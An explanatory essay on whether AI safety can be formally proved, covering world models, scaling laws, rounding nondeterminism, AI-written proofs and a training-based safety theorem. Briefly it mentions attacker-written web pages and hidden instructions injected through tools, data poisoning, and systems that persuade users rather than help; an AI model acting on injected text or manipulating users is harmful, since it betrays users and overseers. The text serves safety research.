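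Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about the starting state. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce over a million. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares the required biology to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

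Even with a perfect simulation of the model, someone would still have to define harm. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so whether a chatbot's answer is misinformation depends on the context in which the reader uses it.

A commenter on Dickson's post calls the criticism uncharitable because the proposals include much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences but doesn't require simulating bodies. The reply works for known pathogens, but the guarantee doesn't cover a new virus missing from the list. Dickson also treats the proponents as demanding a failure rate of zero, although Dalrymple and colleagues allow probabilities. The main objection still applies, since calculating the probability of harm also requires a world model.

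One response is to have AI systems learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a simplified symbolic model as they act, measure how far it departs from their experience, and use it to check their plans. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't make such a model safe, because errors can enter at many stages and lead to unsafe decisions. Planning makes these errors more dangerous. If a model wrongly rates one action in 1,000 as safe and a planner compares 10,000 actions, about ten unsafe actions will be rated safe. If those ten also look the most rewarding, the planner will choose one of them.

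### Accepting an estimate

Dickson does not object to formal models that give rough failure rates. Engineers estimate the strength of a bridge in this way, and Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as an example of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory, which gave engineers good estimates rather than proofs about finished bridges, helped bring the rate below 0.4%.

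In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a predictive theory of neural networks, which they name learning mechanics. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. They want the theory to follow from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, and cover training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be simple, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails. They expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks, where proofs work best.

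One example researchers give is gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way downhill on the loss. If the loss along some direction is ½ax², where a is the curvature and x the distance from the minimum, then each step replaces x with (1 − ηa)x, where η is the step size. The distance shrinks if a is below 2/η and grows if a is above it. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. Later work explains why training doesn't diverge at that point. The law is precise, but it describes the training process rather than any particular output.

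People who accept estimates still need a specification. ARC's researcher suggests leaving hard questions about what is good to the user's later judgement. This raises another technical problem, which is how to tell a system that improves the world from one that only persuades the user it has.

### Scaling laws

In practice, developers mostly rely on tests of each finished model and on trends from earlier ones. The best-known trends are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computation spent on training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and in 2022 fitted this formula to the results:

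loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in nats per token. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The other two are the added loss from a limited model and limited data. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, these two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. Doubling both N and D takes about four times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.89.

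Scaling laws predict average loss well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But these laws are unproven curves fitted to data. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably derive the exponents from the data and the model's design. The constants are also uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed some of the 2022 data in 2024 and refitted the formula, the first term was 1.82.

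Particular abilities are harder to predict, partly because many tasks require a whole series of correct tokens. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right, if the errors are independent. At 99% per token, the chance is 82%. A modest, steady improvement can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Trends can also reverse. On a test of judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did far better. Some abilities are still predictable, and OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

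Researchers can learn almost nothing about rare answers from average loss. Suppose one token in a million determines whether a model gives dangerous instructions, and training lowers the probability of the dangerous token at that point from 90% to 0.1%. If the test text contains the dangerous token there, the average loss rises by only 0.000007 nats, far less than the error of any scaling law.

Tests of the finished model, such as OpenAI's replayed conversations, can partly fill this gap for common faults. But they miss very rare behaviour, and supporters of guarantees worry most about rare, serious failures.

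### From the proved model to the deployed one

A formal proof may be correct but describe a different system from the one people use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one factor in how good the proof is as evidence.

Proofs rarely account for the rounding that happens when a model runs. Many language models run in bfloat16, a format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 1/8, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 both become 20, and a proven lead of 0.05 disappears. Rounding also depends on the order of additions, which can change with the number of requests a server handles together. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a large Qwen model the same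 prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

A proof can account for rounding error. If rounding never moves a logit by more than r, a token that leads by more than 2r in exact arithmetic still leads after rounding, by the same reasoning as in the half-gap test. In a deep network, however, the provable bound r may be large because rounding errors pass through many layers.

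A bound on each token gives a weaker guarantee as the output gets longer. Suppose the probability of a harmful step is at most one in a million at each token, whatever came before. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the probability of at least one harmful step is then at most one in 1,000. For an agent that writes a million tokens during a task, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. A bound that holds only on average over some set of prompts is weaker still, since the model's own output may lead the conversation away from that set.

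Tools add outside text to a model's input, such as a web page that an attacker wrote. They also make the effect of an output depend on the state of the system it acts on. A command that deletes a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the folder contains, so a specification that covers only text can't separate the two cases.

Whenever developers update a model, somebody has to repeat the calculation on the new weights or collect new samples. A sampling bound of one in a billion would again take over five billion clean answers. As Dickson points out, users of an online chatbot also can't tell whether the model answering them is the one in the proof. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the certified weights, but users would still need evidence that the server runs those weights.

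### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of a theorem whose original proof fills 129 pages. Claude's version has 13 million lines and took 11 days. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

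In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any crashes it. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the proofs about small transformers, co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

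Each theorem covers every input under 64 MB, not just those the corresponding fuzz test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report on the project (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

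There are about 10^160,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, far more than the 10^4699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the number of inputs alone doesn't explain why proofs about language models are so hard. Ordinary code has a structure that proofs can follow. If a program copies data in a loop and checks before each copy that there is still room, one argument about a single pass through the loop covers every pass and every length of input. The proof can use the programmer's reason for adding the check. Training doesn't supply such reasons for a model's weights. Gross and colleagues had to discover the structure of their small models themselves, and the parts they couldn't explain made their bounds loose.

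The property being proved is also different. Almost nobody wants a program to crash, so the same specification suits nearly all software. Claude could in principle prove that the program running a language model never crashes, but the proof would hold for any weights, harmful or harmless, so it would not limit what text the model produces. Repairs differ too. A programmer can fix a faulty line and prove the new version correct, but a developer who finds a bad answer usually has to retrain the model, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.

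Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications and models. Dickson expected this in 2024, when he granted that AI would help prove theorems but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling the world. Replying to Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provable safety, accepted most of his specific points but expected AI's growing mathematical ability to change the outlook. The past year supports Omohundro's view of AI's mathematical ability, but the modelling problem remains.

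Software can write some specifications automatically. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in one language and generates the conditions that any correct translation into another language must satisfy. This works because the original program already defines the correct behaviour, whereas there is no equivalent reference for what makes an answer helpful.

Even if AI makes proofs easier to search for, some statements can't be proved. No search will prove that a model sampled at a temperature above zero never produces a certain sentence, because that statement is false. Other statements may be true but have only very long proofs. If a network has no simplifying structure, checking even the shortest proof of its accuracy might take almost as much computation as running the network on every input. The hardness results for ReLU networks suggest that this happens in some cases.

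Another option is to replace the weights with code. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add numbers. A program extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the team proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research direction and offers the analogy that a physicist can usually write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their mother. Much of what language models do may be similarly hard to write down as code.

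### A guarantee that depends on training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reason about how training produces a model instead of analysing the finished weights. They propose a system that estimates how probable statements are, given its training data. Labels in the data would distinguish facts, such as measurements, from claims. An article that calls a vaccine dangerous would be recorded as "this source wrote that the vaccine is dangerous", and the system would have to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. The researchers set out what this labelling must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

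Researchers call the predictor disinterested because training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor estimated would raise the risk of harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still cause some specified harm with more than a permitted probability. To cause such a harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risk by a very large amount or in a coordinated way across many questions.

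The theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The trained predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most C × R in every band, so its overall chance is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and training increases it at most a thousandfold, the overall chance is at most one in a million.

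Nearly everything therefore depends on R and C. The researchers argue that R is tiny because the harm would take many coordinated errors. If a disaster required 100 independent errors, each with a probability of one half, R would be about 10⁻³⁰. But errors in a neural network may share a cause. A single flaw that lowers every estimate of harm could produce all 100 errors at once, and would be far more common than 100 independent errors. The researchers also argue that C is small because nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors. This makes a large increase less likely, but one could still happen by accident, and the theorem must assume that it doesn't.

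Bengio and colleagues also list what their argument does not establish:

- that the predictor avoids harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation;
- that people won't misuse an honest predictor;
- that the training data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers;
- that nobody has manipulated the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictions;
- that the system resists adversarial questions and instructions hidden in its input;
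- that an agent built around the predictor is safe;
- that the predictor reveals everything it has learned, including anything it can't express in words;
- how large the errors in its accuracy are with finite data and computation;
- that several such predictors remain safe when they interact.

The argument also excludes most current chatbots, because developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards answers for their effect on the people or programs that grade them.
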